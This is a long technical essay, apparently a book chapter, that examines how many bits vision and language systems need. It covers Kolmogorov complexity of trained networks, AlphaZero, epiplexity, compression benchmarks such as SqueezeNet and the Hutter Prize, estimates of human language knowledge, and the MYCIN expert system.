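A trained network is itself the output of a program. The training code $A$ takes some data $D$ and a random seed $s$, and produces the weights $w$. The seed is a short number from which the computer derives every "random" choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A program that contains $A$, $D$ and $s$ can repeat the run and print the result, so

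$$K(w) \le |A| + |D| + |s| + c$$

where $c$ covers the instructions to run the code and print. The repeat has to match the original down to the order in which the computer adds numbers, because rounding makes different orders give slightly different sums.

Training a network with ten times as many weights on the same data barely changes this bound, because changing the network's size takes only a few characters in $A$.

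The standard training set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Naming one class out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, so all the labels together take about 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. For someone who already has the images,

$$K(w \mid \text{images}) \le |A| + 12.8\text{ million} + |s| + c$$

A network of 100 million weights is 1.6 billion bits long, 125 times as long as the labels. The people who labelled the images can have contributed at most 1.6 megabytes, so almost everything in the weights follows from the images, the code and the seed.

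A deployed system doesn't have the training images, so this doesn't show that 1.6 megabytes are enough to recognise objects. At 100 kilobytes per image, the full set takes 128 gigabytes, about 640 times as much as the weights. The bound that includes the images is therefore useless for this network, because listing the weights gives a much shorter program.

Most of those gigabytes record details that no recogniser needs, such as the exact brightness of every leaf. *Requential Coding* (2026) presents a way to avoid paying for them. The sender trains a "teacher" network on real data, while the sender and the receiver each keep an identical copy of a "student" network. At every step, both sides use shared random numbers to generate the same long list of candidate examples from the student's own predictions. The sender picks one that could plausibly have come from the teacher and transmits only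 its position in the list. Both copies of the student then train on that example. The cost of a step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a measure in bits of how far their probabilities differ, so the total is

$$|P_{\text{req}}| \approx \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}_i \,\|\, \text{student}_i)$$

When the student and teacher nearly agree, a step takes few bits to send, however detailed the example is. The receiver ends up with a trained student without getting the real data or the teacher. Calculating the code length takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues have used the method on text and images, among other data.

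The student is a new network, so this short description is faithful to the task but not to the teacher. It is also no easier to read, because someone who has the training code and a list of positions still has to run the training to find out what the network does with a photograph of a palm tree.

### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the data from the bound altogether. Their program, AlphaZero, started from random weights and the rules of the game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. AlphaZero uses these to guide a search through possible continuations, which yields improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the actual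 result $z$. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared difference penalises wrong forecasts. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last penalises large weights. The improved network plays the next games.

Since the games are themselves an output of the code, a program that rebuilds the network doesn't have to contain them. If $A$ includes the rules,

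$$K(w) \le |A| + |s| + c$$

The network has tens of millions of parameters, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the length of the short program that trains it, provided the run combines its results in a fixed order. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. If games arrive in whatever order the chips finish, reproducing the network exactly also requires a log of that order. But a run in a fixed order would presumably produce a player of about the same strength.

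The code contains none of what the network learned. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero found its own features, while Stockfish relied on ones designed by hand. During self-play, AlphaZero discovered the 12 openings that human players use most. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), its predecessor AlphaGo Zero worked out the standard corner sequences of Go, from beginner to advanced, and surpassed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours.

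Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. The only setting they adjusted for each game was the amount of noise used to encourage exploration. The differences between the trained chess and Go systems therefore come almost entirely from the two games' short sets of rules and a great deal of computation.

*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that the chess training took nine hours and about 44 million games. Changing the number of games to 1 in the code would produce a network that plays almost at random. The fully trained network beats Stockfish and the other would lose to a beginner, but their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a few dozen bits.

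Kolmogorov complexity is therefore the wrong measure for the argument about length. By this measure premise 1 is false for chess and Go, but that gives no reason to expect a readable player. The short programs are short because they do almost all of their work when they run, and a person who reads the text hasn't done that work.

### Structure within a computing budget

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in January 2026, puts a limit on that work. The name is short for epistemic complexity, and the measure rests on a two-part description of a dataset $X$. The first part is a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the second records which one actually occurred. If $P$ gave the actual data a probability of 1/8, recording them takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The program must finish within $T$ steps. Among all programs that do, choose the one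 with the shortest total:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

The epiplexity is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the length of the remaining record:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, because no program predicts them better than one line of code that gives heads and tails a 50% chance each. If secure generators exist, pseudorandom numbers have nearly the same epiplexity and entropy as coin flips. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since a short program prints them, but an observer without the seed can't find the pattern in a feasible amount of time.

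For recognition, the program only has to predict the labels $Y$ from the images $X$ and can ignore where the images came from. The conditional form is

$$S_T(Y \mid X) = |P^*_{Y|X}|, \qquad P^*_{Y|X} = \arg\min_{P}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(Y \mid X)]\,\big\}$$

with the same time limit.

For ImageNet, epiplexity can't exceed about 12.8 million bits, whatever the budget. A one-line program that gives each class a probability of 1/1,000 encodes all the labels in about that many bits, so the best program can't be longer. Ten times as many labelled images would raise this limit tenfold, so epiplexity is a property of a dataset of a certain size, not of a task. Suppose five of the photographs show a rare species of palm. Getting those labels right saves at most 50 bits, so a 200-bit description of the species isn't worth including. A system faithful to the task might still need that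 description, and a heavy-tailed task has many such cases.

A time limit can also make recognising harder than generating. Without one, a short renderer gives a short recogniser, which can try every possible scene until one renders to the given image. To test the effect of a limit, Finzi and colleagues ran a simple rule for four steps on a row of 32 bits, then had networks predict the outcome with the first few input bits hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as would be expected if the network had to try every combination of them. The measured epiplexity also rose, although the program that generated the data changed only in how many bits it hid.

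The proofs establish much less structure than the measurements suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a dataset of a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40. They admit that this is a very modest amount of structure, and their proof doesn't identify a particular dataset that has it.

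### Rule 54

The clearest demonstration that epiplexity depends on the budget uses an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. Each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and the rules are numbered 0 to 255. Under rule 54, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 001, 010, 100 or 101, and 0 otherwise.

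Finzi and colleagues trained language-model networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, indicating that its data had little structure and little randomness. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so the length of the generating program does not explain the difference.

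One way to predict rule 54 is to apply its table of eight neighbourhoods repeatedly, which takes a short program and many steps. The other way is to use larger patterns that emerge from the rule, such as gliders, which travel along the row and change when they collide. A program that lists the kinds of gliders and what their collisions produce can skip many steps, but the list makes it longer.

To compare the two, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. The comparison included the extra time and description length that the intermediate rows required. Writing out 2, 4 or 8 stages gave no advantage, probably because each jump was still too long to make the prediction much simpler. With 16 stages, each jump covered four steps.

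At small budgets the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain threshold the 16-stage networks suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a network below the threshold has to learn more and more gliders and collisions, until the budget is large enough to simulate the rule step by step. They call this likely rather than certain because a description length doesn't show which patterns a network has learned.

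They also regard the drop as unusual. With natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. If they are right, a time limit rules out exhaustive search and physics simulation as counterexamples to premise 1, because both take more computation than anyone has.

### Whose budget?

AlphaZero still counts against the premise under a time limit, because its training was feasible. The training took nine hours on 5,064 chips, or about 45,000 chip-hours, which one company was willing to use for a board game. Finzi and colleagues set one time limit that covers both training and use. If that limit is too short for the training run, a program that predicts AlphaZero's moves well across a large set of chess positions has to contain something like the trained network. If the limit is long enough, the program can instead contain the short learning code,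 train the network and run it to get the moves. The epiplexity then falls to a few thousand bytes, as it did for rule 54.

For rule 54, though, the program selected above the threshold is readable, because anyone can check an eight-row table and apply it by hand. The program selected for chess leads to the same opaque network as before, so in that case lower epiplexity does not improve readability.

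Vision and language are less exposed to this problem because their training data come from the world, not from anything the learning code can generate. That changes if a simulator produces the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a market simulator that generates crises for a risk model to learn from. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the measured epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse. The same would apply to a robot that learned entirely in a simulated house. Even if its network were hard to read, the network could contain no more information than the learning code, the simulator and the seed.

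One could limit only the time per answer, so that the program has no time to train before its first move. Finzi and colleagues avoid this because it allows models that nobody could find in practice. That drawback is minor here, since premise 1 is about whether a short program exists, not how to find it. The bigger drawback is that the limit seems arbitrary, because a program of a few thousand bytes that trains overnight when first installed and then plays at normal speed is still a chess program.

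A better answer is that readability depends on what a person can work out from a text with a stated amount of effort, and no person can run the training in their head. Silver and colleagues trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. Finzi and colleagues use a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training example. By that rule, training 20 million parameters on these positions takes about $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, not counting the self-play. At one operation per second, a person would need more than ten billion years.

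Putting a reader's budget into the formula for epiplexity gives the wrong result, because epiplexity usually grows with the budget and so is low when the budget is very small. The best program that a person can run by hand is short because it predicts the data badly, and everything it misses counts as randomness. To keep the argument, one has to fix the accuracy and ask for the shortest program that reaches it within the reader's budget. There may be no such program for photographs, however long, because reading the 25 million numbers of a 4K photograph at one per second takes about 290 days.

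This shows that reading a program can't mean running it by hand. People understand a sorting program because they can argue from its text that the output will be in order, without sorting a billion items themselves. A reader can likewise prove from the four lines of chess search that the program never loses a drawn position, without knowing whether it would open with the king's pawn. AlphaZero's training code shows what the training rewards, but a reader can't prove from it that the resulting program plays well. Silver and colleagues had to find that out by having the program play matches.

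A short program may be readable for some questions and unreadable for others, depending on how much computation it takes to get from the text to the answer. Charles Bennett's logical depth, which Finzi and colleagues list as a forerunner of epiplexity, measures something similar. It is the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to produce an object. AlphaZero's weights are deep in roughly this sense, unless someone finds an equally short program that produces them faster.

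Premise 1 can be repaired by restricting it to artifacts from which a person can derive the answers that matter with a stated amount of work. The revised premise would be that any such artifact must contain a lot of information about the task. Exhaustive search and AlphaZero are not counterexamples to this version. However, it depends on the reader and the questions as well as the task, and none of the theorems about Kolmogorov complexity or epiplexity establish it.

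### What people can read in a learning system

Lillicrap and Kording address the difference between learning code and learned content by dividing the description of a system into compact principles and incompressible data. For artificial networks, the principles are the architecture, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces), the learning rule and the optimisation method. These all fit in small equations and recipes, but the data don't. They write that one could read out every image and label to another person, but the listener would not meaningfully understand the whole.

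They value the principles because people can use them. An engineer who knows the learning rule can change it or train a new network for a different problem, whereas the finished weights are of little use beyond the exact task they were trained for. But knowing how to make such systems doesn't tell an engineer what a particular one will do with an unfamiliar photograph.

Their division also leaves out that a long computation from simple principles can produce opaque content on its own. AlphaZero, which Lillicrap worked on, used no data from the world, yet its network is hard to read.

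Lillicrap and Kording extend the division to brains. Human DNA holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, which limits how much heredity can contribute to an adult brain, much as the length of the learning code limits what it can contribute to a network. They hope the true contribution is far smaller, because DNA is very redundant and most of it does not code for proteins, though they concede that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts carry. Only about 20,000 genes code for proteins, and most of those probably have nothing to do with brains in particular. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain develops and learns, rather than how an adult brain does what it has learned.

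The genome bound is loose. Six billion bits are nearly four times the size of the 100-million-weight network above, so the innate part could still be too long to read. Even a much smaller genome wouldn't guarantee that a newborn brain is easy to understand, because growth is also a long computation.

In his exchange with Mayer, Byrnes divided a learning system into a store of information, a learning algorithm that updates it, and an inference algorithm that uses it to produce answers. People write both algorithms as legible code, which also defines every form the store could take. The only unlabelled parameters are the contents of the store after the learning algorithm has run for a while. In a language model, the store is the weights, the learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts them, and the inference algorithm is the arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction of the next word.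 Byrnes thinks the same division would apply if the store were a network of probabilities or a database of symbols, and he expects it to remain true of much more powerful AI.

This makes Mayer's goal of a system whose algorithms have no unlabelled parameters less ambitious than it sounds, because today's systems, including AlphaZero, already meet it. AlphaZero's code defines a set of possible players, one for each setting of tens of millions of numbers, and how training moves through that set. The same code describes both the player that moved almost at random before the first game and the one that beat Stockfish nine hours later. To find out what the stronger player does differently, someone has to run the code and examine the numbers it produces.

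## How many bits vision and language seem to need

Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that vision or language needs a long program, so the evidence for premise 1 has to come from artifacts people have built and tried to shrink. Each size they reach is an upper bound, so a shorter artifact may exist.

### Image classifiers

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has about 60 million parameters, which take 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. In 2016 Forrest Iandola and colleagues presented SqueezeNet, one of the small networks that Lillicrap and Kording cite. It matches AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters and can be compressed to about half a megabyte, or 4 million bits.

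That is a little over 3 bits per parameter. To reach that size, engineers first prune the network, deleting the connections whose weights are closest to zero. They then make the remaining connections share a small set of values, so the file only records which value each connection uses. Finally, they give the most common values the shortest codes.

SqueezeNet matches AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet in half a megabyte. AlexNet's first guess is right for somewhat under 60% of the test pictures, but the best networks now reach about 90%, so SqueezeNet is not faithful to the task.

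Chunyuan Li and colleagues (2018) used a different method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They start from random weights $\theta_0$ and a fixed random matrix $P$ with $d$ columns, and train only a list $z$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

A short seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the code, the seed and $z$ completely describe the trained network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way. A network with about 199,000 weights needed only 750 numbers to reach that level at recognising handwritten digits. At 32 bits each, these take 3 kilobytes.

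Lillicrap and Kording concluded in 2019 that ImageNet networks can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. That is 400 kilobytes at 32 bits per parameter, or 100 kilobytes if 8 bits are enough. They don't say how accurate a network of that size is, and they cite one paper as a possible exception. The limit reflects what compression methods had achieved by 2019, and better methods could lower it.

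They also stress that the compressed networks are no more readable than the originals, even for handwritten digits. Li's method may make networks even harder to read, because each of the 750 numbers shifts weights all over the network, so nobody could say what any one number is for.

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, according to an estimate that Lillicrap and Kording quote. They suppose that people know more than a few bytes about each kind, and possibly megabytes. The total would be 300 kilobytes at ten bytes per kind and 30 gigabytes at a megabyte per kind, so these figures hardly narrow down how many bits human-level recognition needs.

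The upper end is hard to reconcile with the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate, based on people's performance on memory tests, that the working capacity of human memory is about a billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) review his figure and the dispute about it in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. A billion bits shared among 30,000 kinds of object leaves about 4 kilobytes for each, even if people remembered nothing else. But an upper bound based on the number of synapses in the cortex is 10,000 times larger, so megabytes for each kind are not impossible.

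### What an adult knows of English

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate how much information an English speaker has to learn about the language by the age of 18. For each kind of knowledge, they compare a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. If a child starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities and ends with one, the child has learned 10 bits. Their results, in bits, are:

| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
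|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a best guess of 1.56 megabytes for what a person learns of their language, or about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings make up 96% of it, and syntax takes about 700 bits.

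The estimate for meanings assumes 40,000 words and idioms, each occupying a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Someone who learns "accordion" finds out roughly where the word belongs in that space, but may still be unsure whether it covers concertinas. To estimate how much learning a word narrows down its location, Mollica and Piantadosi used 10,000 nouns from the lexical database WordNet and compared the distance $r$ from a word to its near neighbours with the distance $R$ to remote words. They got between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. At 1 bit per dimension, each meaning takes 300 bits.

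The calculation seems to contain an error. It treats $R$ and $r$ as standard deviations of normal distributions and uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(R/r)$ bits per dimension, but the difference in entropy between two such distributions is $\log_2(R/r)$. Correcting this doubles the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is still below the paper's upper bound.

The lower bound for meanings comes from a different argument, which assumes that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each. There are $40{,}000!$ ways to pair the words with the concepts, so picking out the right one takes $\log_2(40{,}000!) \approx 553{,}809$ bits.

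Unlike the sizes of the image classifiers, 1.56 megabytes is not an upper bound on the length of a program, because nobody has written a program that short that uses English as an adult does. The count also leaves out the information needed to define the 300-dimensional space. The position of "balloon" in that space may be close to that of "party", but the 300 bits don't include the song about red balloons or the knowledge of what a balloon looks like. A program would need this knowledge to hold a conversation about balloons, but Mollica and Piantadosi did not set out to measure it.

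### A billion characters of Wikipedia

Some of that knowledge is in encyclopedias. Since 2006 Marcus Hutter, a researcher in the theory of universal AI, has paid people to compress a piece of the English Wikipedia without losing any text. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the current file, enwik9, is one gigabyte long, and each entry's size includes its decompression program. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record in September 2024 with 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character.

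An entry consists of a program and a file that together print enwik9, so the record is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of that text. The program is a very small part of the total. In 2017, when the contest used a 100-megabyte file, the winning entry had a decompressor of 42,448 bytes and an archive of more than 15 million bytes.

The decompressor initially contains little information about English. It predicts the next piece of text from what it has already decoded, uses the archive to correct the prediction, and then adjusts itself. Corrections are shorter when the program gave the correct text a higher probability, taking one bit at 50% and a seventieth of a bit at 99%. Nearly all of the 110 megabytes are therefore corrections. Some were necessary only because the program had not yet learned a pattern, while others record facts that no reader could have guessed, such as the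 birth date of an obscure footballer.

The decompressor keeps what it has learned by the end of the file in working memory, which the rules limit to 10 gigabytes and which is lost when the program stops, so the 110 megabytes don't include it. The record therefore bounds the combined size of a short program that learns as it runs and the accidental details of one text. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the length of an artifact that already contains a model of English when it starts.

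The rules also exclude the best language models. A network's size counts toward the total, so an entry with a network of more than 110 megabytes can't win, however well the network predicts. A 16-gigabyte network that saved a tenth of a bit per character would have to compress about 1.3 trillion characters to save as many bits as it takes up. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file and also counts the program's size, but it has looser limits and offers no prize. Its leader, nncp, uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and reaches a total of 107,261,318 bytes.

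Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether such programs learn syntax, meaning or only formatting, and suspects that recent entries are heavily fitted to this one file. The changes that Orav and Knoll list for their winning program, *fx2-cmix*, give some support to this suspicion. Besides language processing, they include a conversion step made for Wikipedia pages and a new order for the articles. The new order helps the program predict each article from those before it, but would not help it compress other text, such as a newspaper.

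### Bits per parameter

The artifacts that use language best are large networks, and the size of their files overstates what they contain. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained networks on random strings, in which there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They counted how many bits the networks could remember before they were full, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a network with 8 billion parameters, that gives

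$$3.6 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

although the same parameters take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found a lower number when they taught networks invented facts about people and then tested whether the networks could answer questions about them. They got about 2 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes for the same network.

Both figures measure how much a network can hold, not how much the task needs, since a network may store trivia or the same fact in many forms. They also don't show how to compress the network to 3.6 gigabytes, whereas SqueezeNet has been compressed into a smaller file. They do suggest that a network with 8 billion parameters uses less than a quarter of the bits in its file to store what it has learned.

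### Structure in text and in pictures

Finzi and colleagues tried to measure what a network learns, apart from the random details of its data, by estimating epiplexity, the length of the program in the shortest total description of the data that a given computing budget allows. They compared text from web pages, records of online chess games, and CIFAR-5M, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. A neural network generated these pictures in imitation of real photographs, so they are not entirely natural. They turned each picture into a row of 1,024 grey values. Each grey value counted as one token, as did each character in the text and chess records.

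Networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters were trained on up to 5 billion tokens each of text, chess and pictures, with a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then pictures, although the pictures contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each point. At one byte each, 5 billion grey values take up 5 gigabytes, so the structure the networks found in the pictures must take up less than 50 megabytes.

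For larger datasets they relied on scaling laws, formulas that other researchers had fitted to many training runs. These give the average loss per token of a network with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = (N_0/N)^{\alpha} + (D_0/D)^{\beta} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, and the other constants determine how fast the loss approaches $E$. Finzi and colleagues estimate how much a network has learned by adding up, over the whole training run, how much worse it predicted each token than the finished network would have. A network that learns nothing has a flat loss curve and scores zero. One that learns a simple pattern improves quickly and then stops, so its score is low, while a high score requires long, steady improvement.

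With unlimited computing power and a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, the score comes to

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For a trillion tokens, the constants that Finzi and colleagues list in their appendix give the following sizes:

| Data | Structure | Unpredictable remainder | Share of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
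| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3% |
| Video, as learned codes | 0.9 GB | 208 GB | 0.4% |
| Pictures, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 1.7 GB | 600 GB | 0.3% |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB | 0.2% |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.2 GB | 566 GB | 0.03% |

For a more realistic $10^{25}$ training operations, roughly what it took to train one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language models, the same formulas estimate that a description of what the network learned from text would take about 10 gigabytes. The best network for that much computation would have about 1.4 trillion parameters, or 18 for each bit of the description. If the estimate is even roughly right, the network's file is hundreds of times longer than the description.

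However, the estimate is crude. Finzi and colleagues say that it isn't a rigorous upper bound, and that it is typically several times higher than the result of their more careful method, which they used for the smaller datasets. It can also be badly wrong outside the conditions they had in mind. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so for a network of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens it gives 78 gigabytes, which can't be right because the parameters themselves fit in 16 gigabytes.

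The comparison between text and pictures also depends on the unit. A token of text is a word or part of one, whereas a token of a raw picture is a single colour value. For the rows with learned codes, a separate network first translated each patch of the picture into one of a limited number of codes, discarding much of the fine detail. This nearly tripled the measured structure at 32 × 32, though part of the increase may be because a trillion codes cover many more pictures than a trillion colour values. Finzi and colleagues think the codes let the network focus on the content of the picture. Text may score high for a similar reason, because a person who writes about a palm tree has already left out details such as the brightness of the leaves.

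Even the order of the tokens affects epiplexity. It rose when Finzi and colleagues put the final position of each chess game before the moves instead of after them. Working out the final position from the moves is simple, but predicting the moves from the final position requires a better grasp of how games develop. The networks trained with the final position first also became better at judging which side was winning. The games were the same in both cases, so the amount of structure depends partly on what the network has to predict.

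### Modelling a picture and naming it

All the picture figures in the table are for predicting pictures point by point. A program that counts palm trees can ignore most of that detail, so the appropriate measure is Finzi and colleagues' conditional epiplexity, which covers only the labels. Conditional epiplexity is at most 1.6 megabytes for ImageNet's training set, compared with hundreds of megabytes for modelling a trillion colour values.

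No such shortcut is available for language in general. A program that sorts e-mails into spam and not spam can ignore most of their content, and could be quite short. A program that answers questions about anything people write has to produce details as well as recognise them. To give a footballer's birth date, it has to contain the date unless it can look it up in an encyclopedia.

The argument about length should therefore treat vision and language separately. The measurements suggest that naming the main object in a photograph takes between a few hundred kilobytes and a few tens of megabytes, depending on the accuracy and the number of categories. The known systems for general language use take gigabytes, so Premise 1 has much stronger support for language than for object recognition. But vision includes more than naming objects, and a robot that has to predict how a wet towel will fold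 may need much of the information a classifier can discard.

### Is the smallest size still falling?

In vision, the upper bound fell quickly once people tried to lower it. SqueezeNet matched AlexNet's accuracy four years later with an artifact nearly 500 times smaller. This is better evidence that AlexNet was larger than necessary than that vision needs few bits, since nobody had designed AlexNet to be small.

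The Wikipedia record is falling much more slowly. According to the Hutter Prize, it fell 5% in five years, from 116.7 million bytes in July 2019 to 110.8 million in September 2024. The record for the earlier, smaller file fell 17% between 2006 and 2017. Another entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on Orav and Knoll's program and runs faster, which leaves time for a larger network within the limits. Its developers trained a small part of the program beforehand, and the weights for that part take only 23,002 bytes. The rest still learns from the file while processing it.

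Despite this slow decline, language may still be far from its shortest program. If most of the 110 megabytes record facts that nobody could predict, halving the length of everything else would barely change the total. By Mollica and Piantadosi's count, an adult's knowledge of English would take up only about 1.4% of the 110 megabytes. The limits on time and memory also keep the total higher, as the lower total for nncp shows.

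The size needed for a fixed accuracy is falling, but the accuracy that counts as faithful to the task keeps rising. The formula for $S_\infty$ gives some idea of how much more structure a network must learn as a result. For text, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. Each further token adds less, but the total has no ceiling. A heavy-tailed domain would look like this, so the scaling laws lend some support to what Lillicrap and Kording suspected. That support is limited because the laws were fitted to a finite range of network sizes, and the structure they measure includes every regularity in web text, whether or not anyone needs it.

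Researchers who study scaling laws call $E$ the irreducible loss. It is the loss that one family of networks seems to approach as the networks and their training data grow, and a different kind of program might go below it. Similarly, the shortest known program for a task may not be the shortest possible. In 2012 the only known artifact with AlexNet's accuracy was 240 megabytes long, but one almost 500 times smaller has since matched that accuracy.

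## What hand-written systems achieved and where they stopped

The sizes of AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two trained networks, are upper bounds on the length of the shortest program that performs as well. For half a century people have also tried to write programs for vision, language and control by hand, and we can compare the size and performance of each result with the alternatives. A failed attempt supports premise 1 only if the program kept needing more task-specific content. Many projects stopped for other reasons, such as a lack of money or users.

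### MYCIN

An expert system stores its knowledge as if-then rules and applies them with a separate, general program. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) translates some of MYCIN's rules from Lisp into English. Under Rule 37, if an organism's identity is uncertain but it stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is aerobic, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

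MYCIN works backwards from a question. To find an organism's family, it collects the rules with conclusions about families and checks their conditions. If the organism's shape is missing, MYCIN prompts the doctor for it or looks for other rules that could determine it, which may have conditions of their own.

The 0.8 in rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. The MYCIN team explains in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its book on the project, that for supporting evidence $e$ and a conclusion $h$ it roughly stands for

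$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

A rule's factor is the share of the remaining doubt that its evidence removes. Two supporting rules with factors $a$ and $b$ combine to $a + b(1-a)$, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. The scheme works only when few rules apply at once, because twenty-one weak rules with a factor of 0.2 each would push any hypothesis to 0.99.

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and ended up with about 450, plus about 1,000 facts in tables. Rule 37 takes about 300 characters in English, so all the rules would fill fewer than a hundred printed pages.

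*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether that was enough. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had received made up a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing that a program had written ten of them.

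The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80, and the sample was small, at ten cases. Still, MYCIN's treatment would have worked against the actual organism in every case, while three of the prescribers with specialist training each missed one.

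The team never tried MYCIN on a hospital ward and stopped work on its infection rules in 1978, for reasons unrelated to how many rules the task needed. A doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions for each consultation. The program ran only on computers that hospitals didn't have, and no funding agency wanted to pay for both the medical and the AI research.

MYCIN, like the collision-avoidance system that Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe, had a much easier task than vision because people had already reduced the world to a few variables. For example, a person looked down the microscope and decided that a blur was a rod-shaped bacterium. In 1975 MYCIN had 65 such variables, and its team lists a "closed world" with a bounded vocabulary among the conditions for using its method. The computer scientist John McCarthy showed what this closed world left out when he maliciously told MYCIN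 that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it.

MYCIN also bears on premise 3, because its rules were short, in near-English, and fully labelled. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. Yet the team declined to publish the rules for doctors and students, saying they were "not readable as text". The rules mixed the decisive factors with conditions that set the context, left out most causes, and followed a diagnostic strategy that no rule stated. When the team built a tutoring program on the same rules, it found that students lacked a model of the disease that would tie the rules together. So people could trace what MYCIN did in a particular case, but they couldn't learn from the rules why its medical reasoning was sound.

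### XCON

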